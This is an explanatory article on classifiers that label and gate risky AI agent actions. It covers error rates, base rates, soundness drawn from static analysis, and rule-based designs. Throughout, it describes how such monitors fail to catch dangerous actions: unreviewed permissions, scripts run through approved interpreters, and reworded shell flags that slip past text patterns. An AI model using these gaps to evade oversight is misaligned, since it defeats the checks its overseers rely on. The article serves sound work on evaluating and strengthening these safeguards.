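# Classifiers that label risky AI actions: soundness and error rates under distribution shift

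## What an action classifier does and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing operations to other software, such as running shell commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Each operation, together with its arguments, is an action. Many agent systems check an action before carrying it out. An action classifier, which may be a table of rules or a trained model, gives the proposed action a risk label, and a gate uses that label to allow the action, block it or refer it to someone else. The labels usually form a scale of risk, from actions that only read data to irreversible ones.

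Until recently, users did most of this checking themselves. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked them by default to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve requests that often tend to stop reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides what to approve instead. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review.

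### One action from proposal to execution

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system git, a branch is a named line of work on a codebase. It can exist on the developer's own machine, on a shared server (a "remote"), or both. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches.

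In auto mode, the system first checks a command like this against a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, and against any permissions the user has set up. It then lets file edits inside the project directory run without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later. Deleting branches on a server is neither on the fixed list nor a file edit, so the command goes to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic expects the classifier to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

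The gate then blocks the command and returns the refusal and the reason to the agent as if they were the command's output. The agent can look for a safer route, such as deleting only local branches whose work is already merged. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user.

The classifier can judge only the commands that reach it, and a standing permission that matched the deletion command would have let it run unreviewed. Anthropic drops the broadest permissions, such as blanket shell access, when auto mode starts, but concedes that any list of dangerous permissions will be incomplete. In Codex, anything that the sandbox (a restricted environment with limited file and network access) already permits runs without review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous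 human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7.

Coverage is the share of risky actions that reach the classifier. The 7.2% figure does not measure coverage, and the snapshot does not give the number of risky actions among the 9,280 that would be needed to calculate it. That number should be small if the sandbox is good, but this is an assumption about the sandbox. Coverage matters because the share of risky actions the system stops is coverage multiplied by the classifier's catch rate. If 90% of risky actions reach a classifier that catches 83% of those it receives, the system stops about 75% of all risky actions.

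### Why the label belongs to the call

Git can list branches, delete a local branch or delete one from a shared server, depending on its arguments. A single risk label for all git commands would be too high for listing branches or too low for deleting one from the server. A single label for all shell commands would be worse, because it would also have to cover every other program run from the shell.

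*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes StepGate, a system that decides at each step whether a small local model should continue or hand over to a larger one. The paper uses a four-level risk scale for calendar, email, file and search tools.

| Level | Kind of action | Example calls |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Read-only | Search for events in a date range |
| R1 | Reversible, low impact | Draft an email without sending it; add a private calendar event; rename a file in the user's own workspace |
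| R2 | Visible to outsiders, or touching money or privacy | Send an email to an external recipient; share a file externally; reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees |
| R3 | Destructive or hard to reverse | Permanently delete a file; delete a recurring event; bulk-delete emails that match a filter |

The level depends on both the tool and its arguments. Adding a private event with a calendar tool is R1, but the same call would plausibly be R2 if it invited outside guests. Younesi set the boundaries between levels before testing and calls the levels research annotations that carry no guarantee.

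Some systems label whole tools. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), annotators read only a tool's name and description, then assign a level from 1 to 5 based on scope of impact, reversibility and data sensitivity. This is reasonable for choosing which tools to offer an agent, because no arguments exist yet. A gate runs once the arguments are known, so it would lose information if it used only the tool's label.

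Even the full text of a call can fail to show what the call will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that was exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked for a project to be deployed by running a particular compiled tool, which also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. In the other, a database migration command also dropped three tables. Neither command's wording revealed these effects, but a report of what the commands did showed the changed file and a database that had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB.

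Context can also justify allowing an action. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the Codex reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. If the user in the branch example had named each remote branch and asked for its deletion, the deletion would have been just as irreversible but much easier to approve. In a test set, "risky" can therefore mean either harmful if wrong or beyond what the user authorised. An error rate measured under one meaning does not apply to the other, and comparisons between published figures often have this problem.

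### Rules and trained models

A rule-based classifier labels actions using written rules, tables or program analysis. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) built one that labels actions by whether they can be reversed, on a five-level scale from R0 to R4. This scale is different from Younesi's, which also uses the letter R. A registry gives each of 536 tools a base level reflecting its broadest effect, and further rules assign other levels to particular forms of argument. The classifier gives any call it does not recognise R4, the highest level. The same call under the same settings always receives the same label, and anyone can look up the rule that produced it. This makes a rule set a natural candidate for soundness, which means never labelling an action in a stated domain below its true level.

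A learned classifier takes its label from a trained model. The model may be a small one fitted to labelled examples or, as in both coding agents above, a general language model prompted with the criteria. Anthropic's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Such a model can read the user's request in ordinary language and try to judge whether "clean up" extends to a shared server. Because no table of rules determines its answer, the main way to learn how often it errs is to run it on examples and count the errors. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as trading determinism for expressivity. Many designs combine rules with a learned model. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) scores clear cases by rule and sends ambiguous ones to a language model.

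### Four outcomes and a threshold

Counting errors requires a yes-or-no version of both the truth and the decision. An action is risky or harmless, and the gate stops it or lets it run. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) sets out the standard bookkeeping, with "risky" as the positive class:

- a true positive (TP) is a risky action that the gate stops;
- a false negative (FN) is a risky action that runs, here called a miss;
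- a false positive (FP) is a harmless action that the gate stops, here called a false alarm;
- a true negative (TN) is a harmless action that runs.

These counts give three rates. The miss rate is FN / (TP + FN), the share of risky actions let through. Papers often report its complement, recall. The false-alarm rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless actions stopped. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of stopped actions that were risky. Each rate has a different denominator, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. A gate that stopped only one flagrant deletion in a year would have perfect precision but might still have missed nearly every other risky action.

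A threshold turns a multi-level label into a yes-or-no decision. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's gate requests approval for actions labelled R2 or above and leaves the user's existing permissions in force for R0 and R1. If the classifier labels an R4 action R2, that is under-classification (a level lower than the true one), but the gate still stops the action, so it does not count as a miss. If the classifier labels an R2 action R1, the gate lets it through, and that is a miss. If the threshold is raised so that only R3 and R4 need approval, the R4 action labelled R2 becomes a miss, even though the classifier has not changed. A miss rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the threshold, and it can be low even when the classifier often under-classifies actions, if those errors rarely cross the threshold.

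A numerical score allows the threshold to be adjusted in small steps. Turan's guard scores each action from 0 to 100, allows those below the threshold and escalates the rest to a person. It was tested on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard. At a threshold of 10 it escalated 88% of the safe actions, and at 35 it escalated 26%. For any score, raising the threshold sends fewer actions to the reviewer but can add misses and never removes any. To miss nothing, the guard had to escalate nearly every action in the test, though the tradeoff would presumably be much milder on ordinary traffic.

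A gate can also have more than two outcomes. StepGate estimates the probability that a proposed action is wrong and compares it with two thresholds. The action runs if the estimate is below the lower threshold, the local model tries once more to verify it if the estimate is between the two, and the step goes to the larger model if the estimate is above the upper one. Both thresholds are lower for actions at R2 or higher, so a chance of error that is acceptable for drafting an email can be too high for sending one.

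The true labels are partly a matter of judgment. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, and their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer marked 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers may differ less or more, but any measured miss rate depends partly on whose labels the tester treats as true.

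### When risky actions are rare

Take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are risky, and a classifier with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. (Those two rates are Anthropic's published figures for auto mode; the 20 is an assumption for the sake of the example.)

| | Gate stops it | Gate lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | about 17 | about 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 40 | about 9,940 | 9,980 |
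| Total | about 57 | about 9,943 | 10,000 |

The gate stops five in six risky actions and one in 250 harmless ones. Of the about 57 actions it stops, about 17 are risky, a precision of roughly 29%. A user who saw only the blocks would find seven in ten of them mistaken and might conclude that the classifier was worse than it is.

Precision is low here because harmless actions outnumber risky ones by about 500 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. This is the base-rate effect. If both error rates stay fixed, precision rises to about 81% when 200 of the 10,000 actions are risky and falls to about 4% when only 2 are.

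Overall accuracy is even less use. The classifier gets 99.57% of the 10,000 actions right. A gate that allowed everything would get 99.8% right.

Published detectors also have low precision when the events they detect are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that a detector of agent failures with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a precision of 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. Precision was close to 100% on the paper's own test data, where 87% of runs were failures. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. The detector still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of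 cases and the threshold was set to catch about four in five of them.

In the second of those papers, the detectors flagged harmless cases that resembled attacks more often than plainly harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate depended on which harmless cases were in the test. The worked example above treats 0.4% as a constant, but that rate will hold only for traffic similar to the traffic Anthropic measured it on.

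### Why flagged cases cannot reveal misses

The easiest way to check a classifier in use is to review what it flags. Snowflake, a cloud data company, did this with a detector that scans whole agent sessions for users directing agents towards cyber misuse. Of 610 flagged sessions, reviewers confirmed 21 as detections and judged 561 to be authorised engineering and security work. The other 28 were left undecided, with 2 classed as candidate detections and 26 as needing more context.

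This gives an approximate precision of 3.4% if none of the 28 undecided sessions turns out to be misuse, and 8.0% if all of them do. Much of the flagged work, such as permission checks and defensive security reviews, looks suspicious from the outside.

The review of the 610 flagged sessions cannot give the miss rate, because every missed case is among the sessions that the detector did not flag. If those sessions held 2 more cases of misuse, the miss rate would be 2 in 23, about 9%. If they held 200, it would be 200 in 221, about 90%. The review would have produced the same results either way. It also cannot give the false-alarm rate, which requires the number of harmless sessions that the detector did not flag. Snowflake does not present the figures as production accuracy and notes that the detector selected the cases.

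Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases would fix the problem in principle. In the worked example, though, the 9,943 actions that the gate allows contain only about three misses, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,900 actions for each miss found. Testers therefore usually collect or construct risky examples and run the classifier on those. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. However, constructed cases may differ from the risky actions that agents actually propose.

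### How many examples a rate needs

A rate measured on a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that, over many samples, would produce intervals containing the true rate about 95% of the time.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 risky actions, of which the classifier missed 9. Younesi gives a 95% interval of 70.3% to 90.6% for 43 successes on a test set of the same size, so the interval for 9 misses in 52 is 9.4% to 29.7%. At those rates, the 20 risky actions in the worked example could produce about 2 to 6 misses on average. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is much less uncertain, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions. Precision in the example varies only from about 26% to 31% across the whole range of miss rates, which is another reason not to judge misses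 by it.

What if a test finds no misses at all? The estimate is then 0%, but the true rate need not be. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the examples are independent, the chance of catching all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the "rule of three". Finding no misses in 52 risky examples would show only that the miss rate was below about 5.6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 examples with no misses, a figure that Kaur (2026) also gives in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 with no misses, or about 4,700 with one miss. If 20 in every 10,000 actions are risky, someone would have to identify the risky actions in about 1.5 million actions of ordinary traffic to collect 3,000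 of them.

The formula is an old one from medicine, where small trials often find no cases of a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004) use it to choose sample sizes in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. They also repeat an earlier warning that finding zero false negatives in a small sample can make people unreasonably optimistic about a diagnostic test.

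Both assumptions behind the number are easy to break. Three thousand rewordings of one dangerous request are not independent examples, and neither are 3,000 attempts at one task. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found developers reporting near-zero rates from repeated attempts on the same task or the same few challenges. It also points out that a "0%" reported without a denominator or rounding rule does not even establish that the count was zero. The examples must also resemble the actions the classifier will be used on. If a classifier caught all 3,000 commands in a test of varied, risky git commands, the result would bound its miss rate for similar commands but not for database migrations. Even with a miss rate below 0.1%, the classifier could miss a particular command every time if that command is rare in the sample.

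## What it means for a classifier to be sound

A classifier is sound if it never labels an action below its true risk level, even when the action is rare. This is a stricter standard than a low miss rate.

Let $a$ be an action and $c$ its context, meaning anything outside the call that affects its risk, such as who owns a file or what the user asked for. Let $r(a,c)$ be the true risk level and $f(a,c)$ the classifier's label. The classifier is sound on a domain $D$ of actions and contexts if

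$$f(a,c) \ge r(a,c) \quad \text{for every } (a,c) \text{ in } D.$$

The inequality allows a classifier to overstate risk, for example by labelling a read-only action as irreversible, but labelling a single irreversible action as read-only violates it. Anyone who claims soundness also has to state the domain, since nobody can guarantee correct labels for tools that do not exist yet. The domain usually comes with assumptions, for example that the agent's account cannot change anyone's access rights.

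A classifier is sound exactly when it has no misses at any threshold. Suppose the gate stops every action labelled $t$ or higher, and an action counts as risky if its true level is $t$ or higher. A miss is then an action with $f(a,c) < t \le r(a,c)$. If the label is never below the true level, no $t$ satisfies this inequality. If an action's label is below its true level, setting $t$ to that true level makes the action a miss.

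### Soundness in program analysis

The concept of soundness comes from static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it to determine what the program could do. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits et al., Communications of the ACM) describes an analysis as sound if its result models every possible execution of the program. To remain feasible, such an analysis over-approximates, so its result also includes behaviour that would not occur in any real execution.

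Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, is a general theory of how to build such analyses. An analyser might track only the range of each number in a program. If $x$ lies between 1 and 5 and the program computes $y = x - x$, the analyser subtracts one range from the other and computes that $y$ lies between −4 and 4. This range is wider than necessary, but it contains the true value, which is always 0. If the program is safe whenever $y$ is below 10, the analyser therefore proves it safe. If the program is safe only when $y$ is exactly 0, the analyser raises a false alarm. An analysis that never raises false alarms is complete, and *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes completeness as rare.

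A better analyser could handle $x - x$, but no analyser can handle every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates why with an example. A program searches for an even number, from 4 upwards, that is not the sum of two primes, and "opens the safe" only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A gatekeeper that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore settle the conjecture. Running the program would settle it only if the safe opened, because otherwise the search would never end.

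Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no guardrail can block every program equivalent to a given dangerous one while blocking nothing else. They also prove that a finite blacklist cannot block every equivalent program, even if it blocks harmless ones too, because there are infinitely many ways to write a program with the same behaviour. These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests, because a guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs can still be sound. When no algorithm can decide a policy, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) advises writing it on the assumption that whatever enforces it will make errors, and for a sound guard those errors are all false alarms.

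Most agent actions are also much simpler than arbitrary programs. A call that reads a named file has few relevant forms, and a table could list its effects. Rice's theorem becomes a problem when an action runs code. Even then, Pérez-Acle points out, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, not a way to classify every program. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical.

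With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox until the limit expires. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs. A faster checker must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer, and a sound risk classifier declines by giving a high label.

Practical tools usually give up some soundness on purpose, and Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs a string of text as code. An analyser that assumed `eval` could do anything would produce results too imprecise to use, so a practical one may assume that `eval` does nothing unless the analyser can work out the string in advance. Livshits and colleagues call such analyses "soundy", meaning mostly sound with specific, well-identified exceptions, and ask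 researchers to state the exceptions and check how much they matter. An analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" offers little if nearly every program uses `eval`. Similarly, coding agents routinely run scripts, so a classifier that is sound except for scripts would leave out a large part of the risk.

Researchers often reverse these terms when describing bug-finding tools. Smaragdakis (2016) noted in an invited talk that a sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which observes a running program, typically warns only of true ones. Correnson and Steinhöfel likewise call a bug finder sound if the bugs it reports are real, and complete if it eventually finds them all. In both uses, a sound tool's positive results are correct. A verifier's positive result is that a program is safe, so a sound verifier has no misses, whereas a bug finder's positive result is a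 reported bug, so a sound bug finder has no false alarms. A low risk label marks an action as safe, so the verifier's meaning is the relevant one here.

### Tightness

A classifier that labels every action R4 is sound but useless, because the gate would stop everything. Bertrand Meyer, in an article for Communications of the ACM, compares this approach to a bank that prevents fraud by rejecting every transaction. A useful classifier also needs tightness, which is how little a sound classifier overstates risk. One sound classifier is tighter than another if it never gives a higher label and sometimes gives a lower one.

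The draft base labels in Waghmare and Sufi's registry put 333 of 536 tools at R0 and 115 at R4. If those labels are right, a classifier that labels every tool R4 overstates the risk of 421 tools, most of them by four levels.

Meyer warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because people will not search through irrelevant warnings for the useful ones. RacerD, a Facebook tool that looks for errors in how simultaneous parts of a program share memory, shows how hard it can be to reduce misses without adding too many false alarms. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) reports that developers fixed over 2,500 of the errors RacerD found, although its designers never meant it to find every error. Engineers twice tried to reduce its misses, but both attempts created too many false alarms to go into production. Misses are acceptable in a bug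 finder because finding some bugs is better than finding none, and developers can often fix the others later. That reasoning is much weaker for a classifier that decides whether to allow irreversible actions.

### When the classifier lacks a relevant fact

A classifier receives only some of the facts that determine an action's risk. Let $o(a,c)$ be the information it receives. If two situations produce the same information, the classifier must give them the same label, and a sound label has to be high enough for the riskier one. The lowest label that a sound classifier can give for information $o$ is therefore

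$$f^*(o) = \max\{\, r(a,c) : (a,c) \in D \text{ and } o(a,c) = o \,\}.$$

A sound classifier that lacks a relevant fact must assign the highest risk level compatible with the facts it has, because any lower label would be too low in at least one situation in the domain.

Suppose an agent on a shared computing cluster proposes "cancel job abc123". If the job belongs to the user, who can restart it, cancelling it might be R1 on Younesi's four-level scale. If it belongs to a colleague and has been running for a week, cancelling it might destroy work that the user cannot restore, which would be R3. To be sound, a classifier must label the action R3 if its input does not show who owns the job.

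The system could make a lower label sound by looking up the job's owner first. Alternatively, the cluster could prevent the agent's account from cancelling other people's jobs, which would remove the dangerous case from the domain. Soundness would then depend on the cluster's permissions. If an administrator later widened them, the label R1 would become too low without any change to the classifier or the command.

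Many designs weigh the possibilities instead of assuming the worst. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a controller for tool-using agents, multiplies the estimated probability that a call is wrong by the estimated consequence. It distinguishes these run-time estimates from the true values, which nobody observes. If 99 in 100 jobs on the cluster belong to the user, such a calculation may allow the cancellation, which may well be sensible. But the 99% describes one cluster at one time, and the same estimate would be badly wrong on a cluster where most jobs belong to other people. R3 would still be sound there.

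The rule is stricter when a command runs a script whose contents the classifier has not received. The script could contain any program, so a sound label must cover the worst thing a program could do with the agent's permissions. On a developer's machine with access to production servers, that is probably the highest level on the scale. Putting the interpreter (the program that runs the script) on an approved list does not help because, as Franco and Gershenson explain, the dangerous part is then passed as data to an approved program.

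Reading the script can justify a lower-risk label if the code is simple enough to analyse and nothing changes the file before it runs. A sandbox can justify a lower-risk label without anyone reading the script, because even the worst possible script may do little harm if it has no network access and works on a disposable copy of the files.

Waghmare and Sufi label unrecognised calls R4, which applies the same principle to whole tools. They add that a rule for lowering a label should identify a narrow safe form rather than rely on the absence of an obviously dangerous word. A database query that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that does more.

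### Combining two classifiers

If a system runs two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, on every action and uses the higher label, the result is sound if either classifier is sound. If $f$ is sound, then $\max(f,g) \ge f \ge r$ for any $g$. If the system uses the lower label, both classifiers must be sound, because one label that is too low makes the final label too low.

Adding a learned model to a sound rule set keeps the system sound if the model can only raise the rules' labels, though it may add false alarms. Letting the model lower those labels can make the system unsound. Lowering is still worthwhile when both classifiers are sound, because the lower of their two labels is at least as tight as either one alone.

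These rules assume that both classifiers label every action. Many systems instead send some actions to one classifier and the rest to another, so each has to be sound on the actions it receives. In Claude Code's auto mode, tools on the fixed list skip the learned classifier, so that classifier cannot correct a mistake in the list. The interception system in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) takes the more severe verdict when its rules and a language-model judge disagree, but it calls the judge only for some of the actions that the rules have already flagged. Even a perfect judge could not make the system sound, because an action that the rules wrongly allowed would never reach the judge.

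### Sequences of actions

An agent reads a file that contains a password and then sends a message to someone outside the company. On Younesi's scale, reading the file is R0 and sending an ordinary external message is R2. Each label can be correct for its own action. But if the message contains the password, the two actions together disclose a secret, and deleting the message will not undo the disclosure.

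The definition of soundness covers this case if the context $c$ includes everything the agent has done so far. Sending a message after reading a secret then has a higher true level than sending the same message at the start of a session. The partial-information rule requires a classifier that does not receive the history to label every outgoing message as though the agent might have read a secret.

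Waghmare and Sufi use a less demanding approximation. Once a session has read data, their session guard raises a call to R4 if it could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded attacks and could identify the responsible action in 29 successful ones. The guard would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reads from writes. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible way to leak data.

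A session's history may still be too short to reveal a risk. For example, one agent could copy a password into a shared file, and another could send the file the next day. Franco and Gershenson note more generally that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together.

Small harms can also add up. An agent might issue hundreds of refunds, each acceptable, that together exceed its limit. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives staying within a refund limit as an example of a property that Rice's theorem makes undecidable, and argues that guardrails around individual calls cannot cover compositions. The theorem does rule out a general method for predicting from an agent's code whether it will ever exceed the limit. But a gate that every refund must pass through doesn't need that prediction, because it can keep a running total and block any refund that would exceed the limit. Recognising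 a secret in a reworded message is much harder. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) identifies such fallible judgments as one reason the classical theory of monitoring programs does not transfer directly to agents.

### Can anyone know that a learned classifier is sound?

The argument that nobody can know this runs as follows:

1. Soundness is a claim about every action and context in the domain.
2. For a tool such as a shell, the domain is too large to test exhaustively.
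3. Correct labels on the tested actions do not establish the labels of untested ones unless something connects them.
4. In a rule-based classifier, the written rules provide that connection. A trained model offers no comparable reason why its labels must always be high enough.
5. So nobody can know that a learned classifier is sound on such a domain.

The first premise is true by definition. The second fails for small domains. For example, if a calendar tool accepts only 20 possible calls, their risk doesn't depend on context, and the model always returns the same output for the same input, someone could test all 20. Because of the third premise, 299 risky examples with no misses can support a miss rate below 1% but never a rate of exactly zero.

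The conclusion is about what people can know, so a classifier that nobody has shown to be sound might still be sound. A classifier is unsound if it under-classifies at least one action in the domain, so one confirmed under-classification proves unsoundness. Anthropic's classifier missed 9 of 52 risky actions, which makes it unsound by Anthropic's own labels, without the five-step argument. The argument matters for a classifier that missed no risky actions in testing.

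Neural-network verification is one reply to the fourth premise. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so an analyser can pass a whole range of inputs through it at once, as in the $x - x$ example, and calculate bounds on the output. If the lower bound is high enough, the proof covers every input in the range, including those that nobody tested. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the advantage of abstract interpretation as "soundness by construction", but notes that the proofs can still contain errors and the software can still have bugs.

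This reply shows that it is possible in principle to prove things about a trained model. The method is much less useful for the language models that currently label agent actions. The ranges tend to widen as they pass through a network, and in a very large one they may become too wide to prove anything useful. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is easy to give for "all pixel values within a small distance of this image" but hard to give for "all commands that delete something from a shared server". Premise four is therefore best read as a statement about current models and methods.

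Any proof of soundness also needs a written account of the true risk levels, whether the classifier uses rules or a neural network. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks on their rule-based classifier, and all of them gave the expected label. But they derived the expected labels from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. In their view, explicit rules let people inspect the assumptions but don't make them true. Being able to inspect them is still an advantage over a prompted language model, whose assumptions nobody can list.

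### Agreement with a benchmark

Some papers use "soundness" to mean something a test can measure. Yang lists "soundness against the labeled benchmark" as a property that AgentTrust should have. The system has this property if its verdict and risk level match the benchmark's for every scenario, and Yang measures it by the percentage of labels that agree.

An agreement rate counts verdicts that are too strict and verdicts that are too lenient equally. AgentTrust's 95.0% verdict accuracy on 300 scenarios means about 15 disagreements. If all of them were too strict, they would be no evidence against one-sided soundness, but a single verdict that was too lenient would make the system unsound. A classifier that gave every scenario the highest level would never under-classify, but it would agree with the benchmark only on the most dangerous scenarios.

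Recall would be a better substitute, because only misses lower it. Meyer treats it as a measure of how sound an analysis is, and Smaragdakis uses "empirical soundness" for the practice of measuring unsoundness and trying to bring it close to zero. Both quantities still depend on the test examples. Another of Yang's properties is closer to the one-sided definition. When AgentTrust finds several possible readings of a command, it is supposed to use the most severe verdict among them.

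### What can break soundness

A change in how often actions occur cannot make a sound classifier unsound, because the definition of soundness doesn't involve probabilities. If every label in the domain is high enough, the miss rate is zero for any mix of actions from that domain. A company's agents could go from one database migration a year to a hundred a day, and the classifier would still have no misses. The false-alarm rate could still rise sharply if the classifier overstates the risk of migrations more than the risk of other actions.

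A new tool can break soundness if it lies outside the stated domain. Giving the highest label to everything unrecognised protects against this, but not against an update that changes what a familiar tool does. Soundness can also break if an assumption is false, as when the administrator in the cluster example widens the agent's permissions.

The meaning of risk can also change. Meyer gives the example of an analyser that reports some code as unreachable when the program can reach it. This is a false alarm if the analyser only advises programmers about style, but the analyser is unsound if a compiler deletes the code as a result. Similarly, if a company decides to treat customers' email addresses as confidential, looking one up may move from R0 to R2, and a classifier that still labels it R0 is no longer sound.

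## Rule-based classifiers and how they come to understate risk

Written rules are a natural way to try to make a classifier sound, but a rule can be wrong from the start or become wrong when a tool changes. Four recent systems show how this happens. The people who built each system also tested it, so the faults they report are more convincing than the high scores.

### How rules assign a label

The simplest rule-based classifier is a table with one label for each tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and labels each tool by how well someone could recover from a successful call.

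| Level | Name | When it applies | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Show staged changes in git |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Commit changes in git |
| R2 | Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Create a database table |
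| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Unstage changes in git |
| R4 | Irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make good | Run a database query that writes data |

A call with several effects gets the level of its least recoverable effect. The scale measures recoverability, not severity, so an R2 action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A harmless email to an outsider is R4 because deleting it does not undo the disclosure. Younesi's scale rates the same email R2.

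A tool's base label reflects its broadest effect, so argument rules lower the label for narrower forms of the call. For example, a file-editing tool may have a preview option that shows a change without making it, and a rule can lower the label when that option is on. Waghmare and Sufi tested 58 such rules across 40 tools. The first matching rule applies, and a call that matches none keeps the base label. A call that matches two rules therefore gets the label from whichever comes first, even if that label is the lower one.

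Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, uses a fixed series of questions about the call instead of a table of tool names. The first "yes" sets the class:

1. Does the action bind someone outside the system's control, for example by emailing a customer? It is an external commitment.
2. Does it move more money than a preset cap? It is a large payment.
3. Does it move any money at all? It is a small payment.
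4. Does it overwrite or remove something for good? It is destructive.
5. Does it overwrite or remove something recoverable? It is a modification.
6. Does it only add something? It is an addition.
7. If none of these applies, it is read-only.

Like the R0–R4 scale, this scheme treats an email to a customer as one of the hardest actions to take back. The two differ most in how they treat amounts of money. Irreversible transfers of $5 and $50,000 would both be R4, but they can fall into different classes under Chen's scheme. Chen's scheme also deducts an amount from a budget for each risky action, depending on the action's size. When an action would exceed the remaining budget, the system substitutes something safer, such as recording a proposed deletion without carrying it out. A destructive action that fits within the budget still runs. The experiments measure how much the system lets agents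 do at each budget, not how often it assigns the right class.

The answers to the seven questions come from a specification of each tool. If a specification wrongly lists a tool as binding nobody, the software will assign too low a class even if it applies the rules correctly. Chen classes booking a flight as a large payment in one place and as an external commitment in another. The order of the questions favours external commitment, since an airline is a third party.

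#### Text patterns and parsing

Tables work less well for the shell, because this one tool accepts an unlimited variety of commands. AgentTrust, Yang's interception system, matches the text of a command against patterns. It uses 42 patterns to detect warning signs and 170 rules, each with a risk level from none to critical and a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. An action with a warning still runs. The rules cover risks such as recursive deletion, changes to cloud permissions and access to credential files. When several rules match, AgentTrust uses the highest risk level, so the order of the rules has no effect.

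A pattern matches the characters in a command regardless of what the command does. The commands `rm -rf build`, `rm -r -f build` and `rm --recursive --force build` all delete the same directory, but a pattern for `rm -rf` matches only the first. The pattern would also match a harmless git commit whose message mentioned `rm -rf`. AgentTrust reduces the number of missed commands by rewriting each command into plainer equivalents and checking them along with the original.

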